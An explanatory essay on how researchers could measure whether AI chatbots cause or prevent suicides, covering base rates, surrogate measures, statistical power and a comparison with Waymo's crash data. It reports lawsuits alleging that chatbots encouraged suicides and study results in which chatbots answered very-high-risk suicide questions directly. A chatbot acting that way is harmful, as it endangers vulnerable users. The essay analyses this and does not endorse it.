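# Measuring whether AI chatbots cause or prevent rare deaths

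## The question and the measures that stand in for deaths

People bring to AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini much of what they might otherwise bring to a friend, a search engine or a doctor. Some of those people are thinking of killing themselves. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes chatbots as de facto mental health support for millions of people, some of them in crisis, without the clinical validation that role would normally require. Nobody yet knows whether this use raises or lowers the number of suicides. Suicide is rare enough that most studies of chatbot users will record no deaths, and death certificates do not record what the person typed to a chatbot. Researchers and companies therefore measure other things, such as the quality of the chatbot's replies or the suicidal thoughts of its users,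 but it is difficult to infer the effect on deaths from those measures.

Bereaved families allege in lawsuits that a chatbot contributed to a suicide, while some users say that a chatbot kept them alive. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) describes a Canadian mother's June 2026 suit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as the latest in a series. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Stacey Freedenthal, a clinical social worker who specialises in suicide, discusses both kinds of account in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025). By December 2025 she had counted 11 suicides publicly linked to chatbot use, and she stressed that "linked to" does not mean "caused by". She also reports on a woman who told the *Boston Globe* that ChatGPT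 had stopped her from killing herself several times, and on a study in which 3% of participants said, without being asked about suicide, that a chatbot had stopped them from attempting it.

Both claims can be true, because they concern different people. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 144 would die by suicide in a year without it. (That is the US rate; the other figures in this example are invented.) If conversations with the chatbot cause ten suicides and prevent fifteen, 139 people die, five fewer than without it. The families of the ten are right that the chatbot caused a death, and the fifteen are right that it saved their lives. If the chatbot instead caused fifteen suicides and prevented ten, both groups would still be right, but five more people would die than without it.

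The public argument is mostly about this net effect, and no collection of true stories can reveal it. An observer of the million users sees the 139 deaths, but not the 144 that would have happened among the same people without the chatbot, or with a different version of it. Researchers have to estimate this counterfactual number, usually from a comparable group of people. The public is also more likely to hear about deaths than prevented deaths, because a death leaves a record, relatives and sometimes a chat log. Someone whose death was prevented may never mention it, and cannot be certain they would have died, since most people who think seriously about suicide survive.

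### Three causal questions

"Do chatbots cause suicides?" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The individual question, which families and courts ask, is whether the chatbot caused a particular death. The answer depends on whether that person would have lived if the conversations had gone differently or never happened. Chat logs are directly relevant to this. But a person's use of a chatbot shortly before dying is weak evidence by itself, because some users of any popular service will die. Freedenthal draws a comparison with her own profession, citing a study in which roughly 10% of people who die by suicide in the United States saw a mental health professional in the week before. That is almost 5,000 deaths a year, but the number alone does not show that therapy caused them.

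The population question is whether chatbot use changes the death rate. The counterfactual is a world in which the same people have no chatbot to talk to, so the answer depends on what they would do instead. Some would call a crisis line or tell a relative, but others would tell nobody. Saltz and Leibowicz note that some people avoid helplines because they fear being held in a psychiatric hospital against their will. For people who would otherwise tell nobody, a chatbot could be better than no help even if it is worse than a good counsellor. The effect may also differ greatly between users. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 paper on chatbots and mental health, treats many of the benefits as real but also describes a minority of users who drift, over days or weeks, into delusion or a suicidal crisis.

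The version question is whether one version of a chatbot causes fewer deaths than another. Developers face it each time they change a model or a safety rule. It is in some ways the easiest question to answer, because a company decides which users get which version. The answer does not settle the population question, because a new version can be safer than the old one whether both raise the death rate or both lower it.

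A chatbot can also cause fewer deaths than before while total deaths rise. Suppose the developer in the example above retrains its chatbot to end any conversation that mentions suicide. The new version causes four suicides instead of ten, but prevents only five instead of fifteen. As a result, 143 people die, four more than under the old version, although fewer families have grounds to sue. Saltz and Leibowicz raise the same worry when they suggest that cutting off a user in crisis may itself be harmful. Whether real safety changes ever have this effect is an empirical question, and counting harmful cases cannot answer it.

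### How rare suicide is

The base rate of an event is how often it happens in a population over a stated time. For suicide, the usual unit is deaths per 100,000 people per year. This is the number of deaths in a group in a year, divided by the group's population and multiplied by 100,000.

The World Health Organization's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* estimates that 727,000 people worldwide died by suicide in 2021. The world population was about 7.9 billion that year, so the rate was roughly 9.2 per 100,000. WHO's published rate is 8.9, according to UN News (2025). IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) specifies that this figure is age-standardised. Statisticians weight the rate in each age group by a fixed age mix so that they can compare countries with younger and older populations.

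In a typical recent year, about one American in 7,000 dies by suicide. About 49,000 people in the United States died by suicide in 2023, or 14.7 per 100,000. The American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026) reports 48,824 deaths for 2024, or 14.4 per 100,000. The age-adjusted rates were 14.1 in 2023 and 13.7 in 2024. KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) reports a provisional 2025 total nearly 250 higher than the 2024 count.

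The US suicide rate varies widely by sex, age and place. In 2024 it was 23.2 per 100,000 among men and 5.7 among women. It was 13.2 at ages 15 to 24 and 21.4 at 85 and over, and it ranged from 6.3 in the District of Columbia to 30.0 in Alaska. At those rates, there would be 232 suicides a year among a million male chatbot users and 57 among a million female users, even if the chatbot had no effect. When chatbot users are compared with everyone else, a modest difference in who uses the product could easily change the suicide rate more than the product itself does.

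Death counts are also uncertain. Only 86 of the 183 countries in WHO's estimates for 2021 had death registration good enough to use directly. The figures for the other 97, which account for about 61% of the world's suicides, come from statistical models. Officials sometimes record a suicide as an accident or as a death of undetermined intent, and WHO thinks such errors are probably more common for suicide than for most other causes. These errors distort a chatbot study most if they differ between the groups being compared, such as countries with heavy and light chatbot use.

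### From reply to death

The final outcome is the event we ultimately care about, which here is a death. A surrogate is something measured in its place because it is more common, or quicker or easier to observe. Researchers can measure at several points along a rough chain from chatbot to death: what the chatbot says, how often risky exchanges occur, what the user thinks and feels, what the user does, and whether the user dies.

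Chatbot replies are the easiest to study because doing so requires no users. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 30 suicide-related questions to five chatbot models. They asked each model each question 100 times through the ordinary consumer product and 100 times through the interface that software developers use, which produced 30,000 replies. For questions that clinicians had rated very high risk, the consumer products gave a direct answer 4.6% of the time and the developer interface 24.8% of the time. The study measures replies precisely, but it does not show who would ask such questions or what they would do with the answers. Scoring single replies can also miss slower harms. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal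 from other people, all of which can occur when no message is overtly unsafe.

Counts of risky exchanges use data from real users. OpenAI, for example, estimates that about 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent in ChatGPT. In a much smaller study, *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) had a language model read the conversations that 650 adults held with a mental health chatbot named Sona. The conversations set off 50 alerts over 30 days. Such counts depend on what people choose to disclose. Freedenthal cites a study of people who killed themselves, half of whom had told someone in their last week that they had no suicidal thoughts. People may be more open with a chatbot, as she suspects, but nobody has established how much more.

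Researchers mostly learn what users think and feel by asking them. Suicidal thoughts, or suicidal ideation, range from a passing wish to be dead to a specific plan. Glasner and colleagues used one item from a standard depression questionnaire, which asks how often in the past two weeks the person has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. In their first group of 624 adults, 13% reported such thoughts. In the later group of 650, whom the researchers had selected for at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, 20.5% did. A single item like this doesn't distinguish a fleeting wish from a settled intention, and it also counts people who think of hurting themselves but have no wish to die.

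Measures of users' behaviour need to distinguish suicide attempts from self-harm. A suicide attempt is non-fatal self-injury with at least some intent to die. Self-harm is deliberate self-injury or self-poisoning, whatever the intent, and some studies also count fatal cases. The distinction depends on intent, which people cannot always report. In 2025 the main US household survey of mental health began asking adolescents about self-harm without suicidal intent. SAMHSA (2026), the federal agency that runs the survey, found that 11.2% of 12- to 17-year-olds reported it in the past year, while another 2.9% were unsure and 5.6% preferred not to answer.

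Events become rarer at each step along this chain. SAMHSA's figures imply that out of every 100,000 American adults in 2025, about 5,300 had serious thoughts of suicide, 1,800 made a plan and 900 made an attempt. Dividing the adult share of the national death count by the adult population gives roughly 18 deaths per 100,000. So for each death, around 50 adults attempted suicide and 300 seriously considered it. WHO gives a less precise worldwide figure of possibly more than 20 people attempting suicide for each adult who dies. The attraction of surrogates is that a study that would record one death might record 50 attempts.

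Not everyone passes through every stage of the chain in order. Saltz and Leibowicz emphasise that people move towards crisis and back again, sometimes within one conversation, and someone may die without having disclosed anything to a chatbot or a clinician, or in a survey. Adjacent measures can also show different patterns. American women make about three suicide attempts for every one by a man, yet almost four men die by suicide for every woman. An attempt by a man is therefore about twelve times as likely to be fatal, so a product that prevented attempts mainly among women would prevent far fewer deaths than the fall in total attempts suggested.

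Trends in attempts and deaths can also diverge. The estimated number of US suicide attempts rose from 1.5 million in 2023 to 2.2 million in 2024, according to the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention's *National suicide rate remains stable*, while deaths fell slightly. Some of that rise may be noise, since the attempts come from a survey and the deaths from death certificates. Survey results clearly depend a good deal on how people are asked. CDC's *Suicidal Thoughts & Behavior* reports that 10% of US high-school students said in 2023 that they had attempted suicide in the past year, whereas SAMHSA's survey of 12- to 17-year-olds gives 2.9% for 2025. The ages and years differ somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a threefold gap.

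Still, evaluators have strong practical reasons to stay near the start of the chain. Cantor and colleagues tested their five models over three days in March 2026, whereas final US death statistics usually appear 11 months after the year they describe, partly because some causes of death take time to investigate (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026, *Mortality in the United States*). Small studies are also unlikely to observe any suicides. Glasner and colleagues followed 650 people for 30 days, 133 of whom had reported suicidal thoughts at the outset. At the national suicide rate, about 0.008 deaths would be expected among all 650 in that time, and even at twenty times that rate, the expected number would be less than one fifth of a death.

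## How large a study must be to detect a change in deaths

A study as small as that of Glasner and colleagues has too little statistical power to have much chance of showing whether a chatbot changes the suicide rate. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing a real effect. For suicide, that can require anywhere from a few thousand people to more than a hundred million, depending on who takes part and how large the effect is.

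### Counting deaths rather than people

Suppose a company randomly splits its users into two equal groups, gives each group a different version of its chatbot, and counts the suicides in each. The counts will usually differ a little by chance, even if the versions are equally safe. Researchers express the difference as a hazard ratio (HR), which is the suicide rate in one group divided by the rate in the other. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 0.8 means a rate 20% lower. The sample size calculation uses the natural logarithm of this ratio, ln HR, which is 0 when the rates are equal and moves the same distance from 0 whether the rate halves or doubles.

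How far chance can move ln HR depends on the number of deaths and hardly at all on the number of survivors. If the groups record d₁ and d₂ deaths, the standard error of ln HR (its typical chance variation) is about √(1/d₁ + 1/d₂). When the total number of deaths, D, splits roughly evenly between the groups, this is about 2/√D. A hundred deaths then give a standard error of about 0.2, and halving it takes four hundred.

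By convention, a result counts as statistically significant if ln HR lies more than 1.96 standard errors from 0, which happens 5% of the time when there is no real effect. For 80% of studies to clear that bar, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. So the true ln HR must be 2.8 standard errors from 0, or 2.8 × 2/√D. Solving for D gives

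D = 4(1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)² ≈ 31.4 / (ln HR)²

For a 20% reduction, ln 0.8 is −0.223 and its square is 0.0498, so the study needs about 630 deaths across both groups.

The base rate then determines how many people researchers must follow, and for how long, to observe 630 deaths. At the US rate, one group would have 14.4 suicides per 100,000 people per year and the other, with the 20% reduction, would have 11.5. The average is 13.0, so 630 deaths require about 4.9 million person-years, which could mean following 4.9 million people for one year or 490,000 people for ten.

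A study can be much smaller if it recruits people at higher risk. *Prevention of suicide* (Gunnell and Frankel, 1994) puts the risk of suicide at 1% in the year after an episode of self-harm. That is 1,000 per 100,000, or about seventy times the US rate. The table applies the formula to both populations.

| Reduction in suicides | Deaths needed | Person-years at the US rate | Person-years in the year after self-harm |
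|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65 | 600,000 | 8,700 |
| 20% | 630 | 4.9 million | 70,000 |
| 15% | 1,190 | 8.9 million | 128,000 |
| 5% | 11,900 | 85 million | 1.2 million |

The formula divides by the square of the effect size, so detecting an effect a quarter as large takes roughly sixteen times as many deaths. Detecting a 25% increase takes 630 deaths, the same as a 20% reduction, because 1.25 is 1/0.8. A study too small to detect a benefit is therefore usually too small to rule out a harm of similar size.

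Results from studies of high-risk people may not hold for anyone else. A chatbot could help people who have recently harmed themselves and are in treatment, but harm people who have never seen a clinician. Researchers also often exclude high-risk people, even though including them would give a trial more power. The Institute of Medicine's *Reducing Suicide* (2002) cites a 1997 review that found only 20 clinical trials that had selected suicidal participants. Of the 13 trials in outpatients, six excluded people at high risk. None of those six showed a significant effect, while six of the other seven did.

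### Published sample sizes and the trials researchers ran

The Institute of Medicine also published sample sizes, which fit the formula well. It calculated that a study needs 1,826 people in each group to distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk with 80% power. Such a study would have about 55 events on average. The formula gives 51 for the same one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in only one direction and so needs a little less data than a two-tailed test. The groups are small because the example combines a very high risk with a very large effect.

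Its other calculations are for measuring a single suicide rate, which is simpler than comparing rates. Estimating a rate of 50 per 100,000 to within 25 either way, with 95% confidence, takes 30,717 people. Estimating a rate of 1,000 per 100,000 to within 500 takes 1,522. Each sample would be expected to contain about 15 deaths, which is enough to estimate a rate to within half its value in any population. At 10 per 100,000, close to the worldwide suicide rate, an estimate with the same relative precision takes about 100,000 people, even at a slightly lower confidence level.

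After the British government set a target of cutting suicides by 15%, Gunnell and Frankel found no single intervention that a well-conducted randomised trial had shown to reduce suicide, and warned that trials would have to be very large. By the formula, a trial of an intervention that cut suicides by 15% would need about 1,190 deaths, and 128,000 participants even if all of them had recently harmed themselves. The trials they found were far smaller. One, at a suicide prevention centre in Los Angeles, had 400 participants. Another tested regular contact with former psychiatric patients who had dropped out of follow-up. After four years, 12 of the patients who received contact (3%) and 20 of those who did not (4%) had killed themselves.

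That difference looks like a reduction of about a quarter, which would be a major achievement if real. But a trial with 32 deaths has only about a 13% chance of detecting a reduction of that size. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from roughly 60% fewer suicides to roughly 50% more. The trial was therefore close to uninformative, though it is sometimes described as negative.

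Even combining many trials can leave too few deaths to detect a change. *Decreased suicide rates in recent antidepressant clinical trials* (Khan, Fahl Mar and colleagues, 2018) pooled safety data on 40,857 patients from the approval programmes of 14 antidepressants. Because most of the trials were short, the data covered only 10,890 person-years and 42 suicides. In the programmes approved before 2000, the suicide rate per 100,000 person-years was 644 on the drugs and 471 on placebo. In the later programmes, it was 26 on the drugs and 174 on placebo. The earlier rates seemed to favour placebo and the later ones the drugs, but neither difference was statistically significant. Each of the later rates came from a single death, and the patient in the placebo group died before taking a first dose. The confidence interval for the later drug rate ran from 0.7 to 144.

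Suicide researchers know this problem well. When O'Connor and Portzky (2018), in *Looking to the Future*, asked 32 experts from 12 countries about the main challenges in the field, the most common answer was unreliable data due to low base rates and small samples. They add that almost all randomised trials of treatments have had too little power to detect a change in suicides. *The challenge of suicide prevention* cites, as an example, a review of 18 trials of cognitive behavioural-based psychotherapy, which found that fewer people repeated self-harm but that there were too few suicides to assess. Even a later trial of outreach programmes, with 18,882 patients, was far smaller than the 70,000 person-years in the table.

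### When a small study finds no deaths, or finds an effect

Small studies often report no deaths. By the rule of three, if no deaths occur among n people, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n. If each person's risk is p, the chance that all n survive is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. Any risk above 3/n would produce at least one death more than 95% of the time, so observing none is evidence against a risk that high.

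If 1,000 people use a chatbot for a year and none of them dies by suicide, the true rate could still be as high as 300 per 100,000, about twenty times the US rate. To show that the rate was no higher than the US average, a study would need about 20,800 person-years without a suicide. But a group with exactly the US rate would average three suicides over that time and have only a 5% chance of none, so such a study could easily fail to show that a safe chatbot is safe.

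When a small study does find a significant effect, it is likely to overstate its size. Suppose a chatbot really reduces suicides by 20%, and a trial records 50 deaths. The standard error is 0.28, so an observed reduction is significant only if it is at least 43%. About one trial in eight would find a reduction that large by luck, and all of those trials would overestimate the true effect by at least a factor of two. If journals and newspapers mainly report significant results, most published estimates will be far too large. With 20 deaths, the threshold rises to a 58% reduction, and about one in eleven significant results would point in the wrong direction. A trial with 630 deaths would overstate the effect much less, because an observed reduction of 15% is enough for significance.

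Before-and-after comparisons in small populations can mislead in a similar way. Gunnell and Frankel describe a programme that taught general practitioners on the Swedish island of Gotland, population 56,000, to recognise and treat depression. Suicide fell in the following year but rose again two years after the programme, and they thought the fall might have been random. At the current US rate, a population of that size would have about eight suicides a year. With no change in the underlying risk, it would have five or fewer in nearly one year out of five, and eleven or more about as often. If a programme were evaluated after a year with five or fewer, suicides would appear to have fallen by a third or more.

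### Effects on a few vulnerable users

The examples so far assume that a chatbot changes everyone's risk by the same proportion. But most users are probably in no danger, and the chatbot may change the risk for only a small group. Suppose 1% of users account for 10% of the suicides, and the chatbot halves the risk among them but has no effect on anyone else. Total suicides then fall by 5%. To detect this among all users, a study would have to record 11,900 deaths over 85 million person-years. If researchers could identify the vulnerable 1% in advance and study only them, they would have to record 65 deaths over about 60,000 person-years.

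The same dilution occurs when people in a trial do not use what the researchers offer them. If only a quarter of the group with access to a chatbot talk to it, a 20% effect on those who do becomes a 5% effect on the group. Leaving out the people who ignored it would restore the larger effect but make the comparison unreliable, since people who choose to use a chatbot may differ in risk from those who do not.

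Harms and benefits can also partly cancel out. The chatbot in the opening example caused ten suicides per million users and prevented fifteen, a net fall of 3.5%. A study would need about 25,000 deaths and nearly 180 million person-years to detect that fall, even though the chatbot changed whether 25 people in every million lived or died. A null result in a much smaller study would be compatible with this chatbot, with a harmless one, and with one that did more harm than good.

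### Enough users, but no record of who died

An academic trial could not reach these numbers, but a study of the largest chatbots could. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, who die by suicide at the worldwide rate of 9.2 per 100,000 a year. About 46,000 would die by suicide each year, or nearly 900 a week. If the company randomly assigned half its users to each of two versions, the 630 deaths needed to detect a 20% difference would occur within a week. The 11,900 needed to detect a 5% difference would take a little over three months.

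The company, however, does not know which users have died. An inactive account may belong to someone who has died, lost interest or opened a new account. The deaths that become public, such as the 11 Freedenthal counted, are a tiny and unusual sample.

A company that could identify only one in a hundred deaths would still collect the 630 deaths it needs in about a year and a half, and the hazard ratio would be right as long as the company missed the same share of deaths in both groups. Lawsuits and news reports don't meet that condition because they tend to reveal a death when the chat log looks bad. A version that wrote more alarming replies would therefore seem to cause more deaths even if it did not. Linking accounts to death registers would be a better method, though it has problems that a later section discusses.

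Random assignment would matter just as much in a study this large, because more deaths reduce the effect of chance but not the effect of differences between the groups. With 46,000 deaths, a gap of only 1.8% in the suicide rate would be statistically significant. But if users chose their own version of the chatbot, and one group was 52% male and the other 50%, the difference in sex ratio alone would produce a gap of about 2.4% at US suicide rates.

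### Driverless cars

The same calculation applies to driverless cars, but their developers have much better records. They know how many miles their cars have driven, and US regulators require them to report crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how many miles it would take to demonstrate that such cars are safe. They used a US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the US rate.

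Showing an improvement takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if driverless cars had a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, demonstrating this with 80% power would take about 11 billion miles. Over that distance the cars would be involved in roughly 100 deaths. This is fewer than the 630 in the two-group example, partly because Kalra and Paddock used a one-tailed test but mainly because Americans drive so many miles that chance barely affects the human rate. Only the driverless cars' deaths add much uncertainty. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) notes that people commonly consider the amount of crash-free driving needed for such demonstrations unaffordable.

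Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel in five US metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. At Kalra and Paddock's rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over that distance. Waymo acknowledges that it does not yet have enough miles to test for a difference in deaths. It does not report deaths separately, but it reports large reductions in more common outcomes. Based on its published percentages, human drivers would have had about 1,024 crashes with an injury over the same distance, and its cars had about 183, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the figures are about 58 for human drivers and 3 for Waymo, a reduction of 95%.

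In September 2026 Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. The number is the difference between the expected and actual injury crashes, assuming at least one injured person in each. No one can identify these people, but the estimate is credible because the company can count miles and crashes for both its own cars and human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

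Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-or-fatal crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta because its cars had none in either city. They had driven 67 million miles in Los Angeles, so by the rule of three the true rate there is unlikely to exceed 0.045 per million miles, well below the human benchmark of 0.15. They had driven only 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, where the true rate could be as high as 0.35, above the human benchmark of 0.22.

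A good comparison also depends on the benchmark. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so Waymo weights its benchmark by where its cars drive. It cannot adjust for time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages. It also compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk ones. Many of its passengers might otherwise have taken a taxi, but public data on taxi and ride-hailing crashes are too sparse for that comparison. These problems are unlikely to reverse reductions of 82% and 95%, but they could easily reverse a 5% effect, and a chatbot's effect may be no larger than that.

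### Do fewer injury crashes mean fewer deaths?

The size of the reduction depends on which crashes are counted, so we can't assume that deaths have fallen by 82% because injury crashes have. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an early comparison at 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo's rate of police-recorded crashes was 55% lower and its rate of injury crashes was 80% lower. The later figure for serious-or-fatal crashes is 95%, so the reduction seems to grow with severity, which is encouraging.

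The mix of crashes has changed too. In Waymo's data, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. Rear-end collisions made up nearly half of the injury crashes involving Waymo's cars, compared with about a sixth of those expected of human drivers. If rear-end collisions are less deadly than the crashes that have nearly disappeared, as seems likely, deaths have fallen by more than injuries. Using human drivers' ratio of deaths to injuries to estimate Waymo's deaths would in this case overstate them.

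The 95% figure does not by itself show that Waymo's cars reduce deaths. Waymo sensibly combines deaths with serious injuries, because a technology that caused few serious injuries but many deaths would look safe if only the injuries were counted. However, the human total of 58 consists mostly of injuries. If all three of Waymo's serious-or-fatal crashes had killed someone, its cars would have been involved in about as many deaths as human drivers at the national rate, and the combined figure would still have fallen by 95%. There is no reason to think this happened, but the combined figure cannot rule it out. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see the cars' restriction to pre-mapped urban roads as a limit on the data.

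Waymo has tried to study deaths more directly by simulating how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about how humans kill people on the road, but it cannot reveal a new kind of fatal error that only software makes.

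If the true reduction in deaths is around 80%, death counts could confirm it fairly soon. At Kalra and Paddock's death rate, detecting an effect that large with 80% power takes about 670 million miles. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles to the end of March, and its cars drove about 50 million more in the following three months. At that pace, they would reach 670 million in about two years.

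The case that Waymo's cars reduce deaths is strong, in large part because almost every traffic death requires a crash. A car that avoids nearly all serious crashes therefore removes nearly all the opportunities for a death. A chatbot's replies are much less closely linked to suicide, since a user can die by suicide even if the chatbot never gives a reply that experts consider dangerous.

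## When one measure can stand in for another

Unlike the case for injury crashes, the case for a surrogate often rests only on a correlation. A measure can predict death well and still be a poor guide to whether a treatment prevents death. For example, people with suicidal thoughts are more likely to die by suicide than people without them, but that does not show that a chatbot that reduces suicidal thoughts also reduces suicides.

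Suppose that users who tell a chatbot they want to die are at much higher risk than other users. If the developer makes the chatbot answer every such message with the same list of hotlines, some users will stop sending them. The messages become rarer, but those users are in as much danger as before. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) gives a medical example. In people with AIDS, a fall in CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, predicts earlier death, but CD4 counts turned out to be of limited use in judging whether a drug helps patients live longer.

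### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set a much stricter standard than correlation. By his definition, a measure is a surrogate only if testing whether a treatment affects the measure is also a valid way to test whether it affects the final outcome. He then proposed a criterion that researchers could check: once we know a person's surrogate, knowing which treatment they had tells us nothing more about their final outcome. If T is the final outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, statisticians usually write this as

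f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S)

where f is a probability distribution and the vertical bar means "given".

Suppose Z is access to a chatbot, S is whether a person has suicidal thoughts, and T is whether they die by suicide. The criterion holds if people with suicidal thoughts have the same risk of death with or without the chatbot, and people without suicidal thoughts do too. The overall risk in either group is

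P(death) = P(ideation) × P(death | ideation) + P(no ideation) × P(death | no ideation)

If the chatbot changes neither of the two conditional risks, it can change deaths only by changing how many people have suicidal thoughts. A fall in that number then means a fall in deaths, as long as people with suicidal thoughts have a higher risk of death than people without them.

A surrogate with more than two levels can meet the criterion and still be misleading. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed an example with two groups of 500 patients. The bad outcome happens to 20% of patients at the lowest level of the surrogate, 50% at the middle level and 80% at the highest. The treatment moves 100 patients from the middle level to the lowest and another 100 from the middle to the highest. This changes the surrogate a great deal, but 280 patients in each group have the bad outcome. A chatbot could have this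 effect if it relieved some people's vague suicidal thoughts and turned other people's into plans.

Even a sensible surrogate can fail the criterion because of where researchers set the cutoff. Prentice considered using advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death in trials of mammography. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women outside it have almost no risk of dying from breast cancer, but narrow enough that women inside it have the same risk whether or not they were offered screening, and these requirements conflict. The same problem arises with a questionnaire item that puts a passing wish to be dead and a specific plan for suicide in one category. If a chatbot helped people who had plans get to the point where they had only passing wishes, deaths could fall without any change in the share of people who report suicidal thoughts.

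Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that met his standard. He pointed to a large heart disease trial in which the treated group had better blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol than the control group by the end, but without the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

### Why trials can seldom confirm the criterion

A trial can more easily show that a surrogate fails Prentice's criterion than that it meets it. If the treatment still affects deaths among people with the same surrogate value, the surrogate doesn't capture the treatment's whole effect. If the trial finds no such effect, the surrogate may capture everything, or the trial may be too small to detect the rest, since almost any measure would appear to meet the criterion in a small enough trial.

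Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed estimating how much of a treatment's effect the surrogate explains. If β is the treatment's effect on the final outcome, and β_S is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate, the proportion explained is 1 − β_S/β. In their example, 3,806 men with high cholesterol took either a cholesterol-lowering drug or a placebo for an average of 7.4 years. In the drug group, 6.9% had a heart attack or died of coronary heart disease, compared with 8.8% in the placebo group. The drug's effect on a logarithmic scale was −0.26, which shrank to −0.13 after adjusting for the men's cholesterol levels one year into the trial. Cholesterol seemed to explain half of the benefit, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 7% to 591%.

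By their calculations, a trial has a good chance of showing that a surrogate explains at least half of an effect only if the effect is about four times its standard error. For a treatment that cuts suicides by 20%, the formula in the previous section implies that the trial would need to record about 1,300 deaths, twice as many as it would need to detect the effect. A trial that large would show whether the treatment works, so nobody would need the surrogate to evaluate it.

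The proportion explained is not really a proportion either, because it can exceed 100%. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) reports a value of 134% in two ovarian cancer trials. The value was above 100% because the estimated treatment effect changed direction after adjustment for the surrogate.

### Associations between people and between trials

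Buyse and colleagues recommended replacing this single number with two. The individual-level association measures whether people with a better surrogate also have a better final outcome. It is the squared correlation between the two, after adjusting for which trial people were in and which treatment they had. The trial-level association measures whether treatment effects on the surrogate predict treatment effects on the final outcome. If a is the effect on the surrogate in a given trial and b is the effect on the final outcome, it is, in its simplest form,

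R²(trial) = cov(a, b)² / (var(a) × var(b))

where the covariance and variances are taken across trials. A value of 1 means that the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the final outcome exactly, and 0 means that it is no help.

An evaluator who wants to know whether a chatbot saves lives needs a high trial-level association, which a high individual-level association does not guarantee. The trial-level association can also be high when the individual-level one is low. For example, one person's answer to a question about suicidal thoughts may depend so much on their mood that day that it predicts little about them, yet the average over thousands of people could still track the effect of a treatment.

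Buyse and colleagues used data from four trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, with 1,194 patients, to test the time until the cancer progressed as a surrogate for survival. They accepted the surrogate because the trial-level association was about 0.94 and the individual-level association about 0.89. They also tested vision after six months as a surrogate for vision after a year in people with macular degeneration, an eye disease. The trial-level association was 0.69 and the individual-level association 0.48, which they judged too low, even though both measures were of vision, only six months apart.

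The ovarian cancer result comes from four trials, all of which compared the same two drug combinations. Four trials were too few for the method, so the researchers mostly compared treatment centres within trials. The high association shows that progression tracked survival across centres for that comparison, but it is much weaker evidence about a drug that works differently.

For suicide, the main obstacle is again the small number of deaths. Researchers have to estimate the treatment's effect on deaths in each trial, and in a trial with ten suicides and no true effect, chance alone can produce a hazard ratio from about 0.3 to 3.5. With errors that large, even a perfect surrogate would appear to predict very little unless researchers had a great many trials and allowed for the noise.

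### Fewer suicidal thoughts and more suicides

A treatment can improve a surrogate that correlates with better outcomes and still make the final outcome worse. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this the surrogate paradox and showed that it can happen even with surrogates that satisfy several formal definitions. It has happened with two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths.

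Suppose that 10% of people have suicidal thoughts without a chatbot and 6% have them with it. The risk of suicide is 1% among people with suicidal thoughts in both groups. Among people without such thoughts it is 0.1% normally, but the chatbot raises it to 0.18%, perhaps because some of them talk to it late into the night and see less of their friends. The total risks are

Without the chatbot: 0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 0.1% = 0.19%

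With the chatbot: 0.06 × 1% + 0.94 × 0.18% ≈ 0.23%

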